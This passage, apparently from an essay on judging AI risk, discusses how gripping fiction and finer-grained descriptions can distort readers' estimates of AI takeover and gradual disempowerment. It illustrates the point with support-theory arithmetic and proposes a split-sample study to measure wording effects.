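If a better story did work, it would offset one distortion with another. Suppose a reader should give AI takeover and gradual disempowerment a 5% chance each, but a gripping novel has raised her estimate for takeover to 10%. An equally gripping novel about disempowerment then raises her estimate for that to 10% too. She now compares the two risks correctly, which helps if she is dividing a fixed research budget between them. But her estimates now add up to 20%, twice what they should, so she may spend too much on AI risk as a whole.

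Hirt and Markman's results suggest that reading a second catastrophe story might lower a reader's estimate of how likely the first one is. But their students were choosing between rival answers to one question, while a reader may treat two catastrophes as two reasons to worry. A third story, in which people notice the problems and AI goes well, would give the reader an alternative to both.

Describing a neglected risk in more detail can also overcorrect, even when the description isn't dramatic. In the terms of support theory, suppose someone gives takeover a support of 2, gradual disempowerment 2 and no catastrophe 16, so she puts each catastrophe at 10%. Suppose also that the evidence for disempowerment merits a support of 3, which would make it 14%. If a description splits disempowerment into lost wages, lost votes, captured governments and automated culture, and she gives each part a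 support of 1, her estimate for disempowerment rises from 10% to 18%, overshooting the 14% that the evidence merits, while her estimate for takeover falls to 9%.

Splitting takeover into four parts as well would make the comparison fairer but would raise the total again. Researchers could instead ask one group about disempowerment as a whole and another about its parts. If the two groups' estimates were 10% and 18%, the difference would measure the effect of the wording, but researchers would still need other evidence to decide which figure is closer to the truth.
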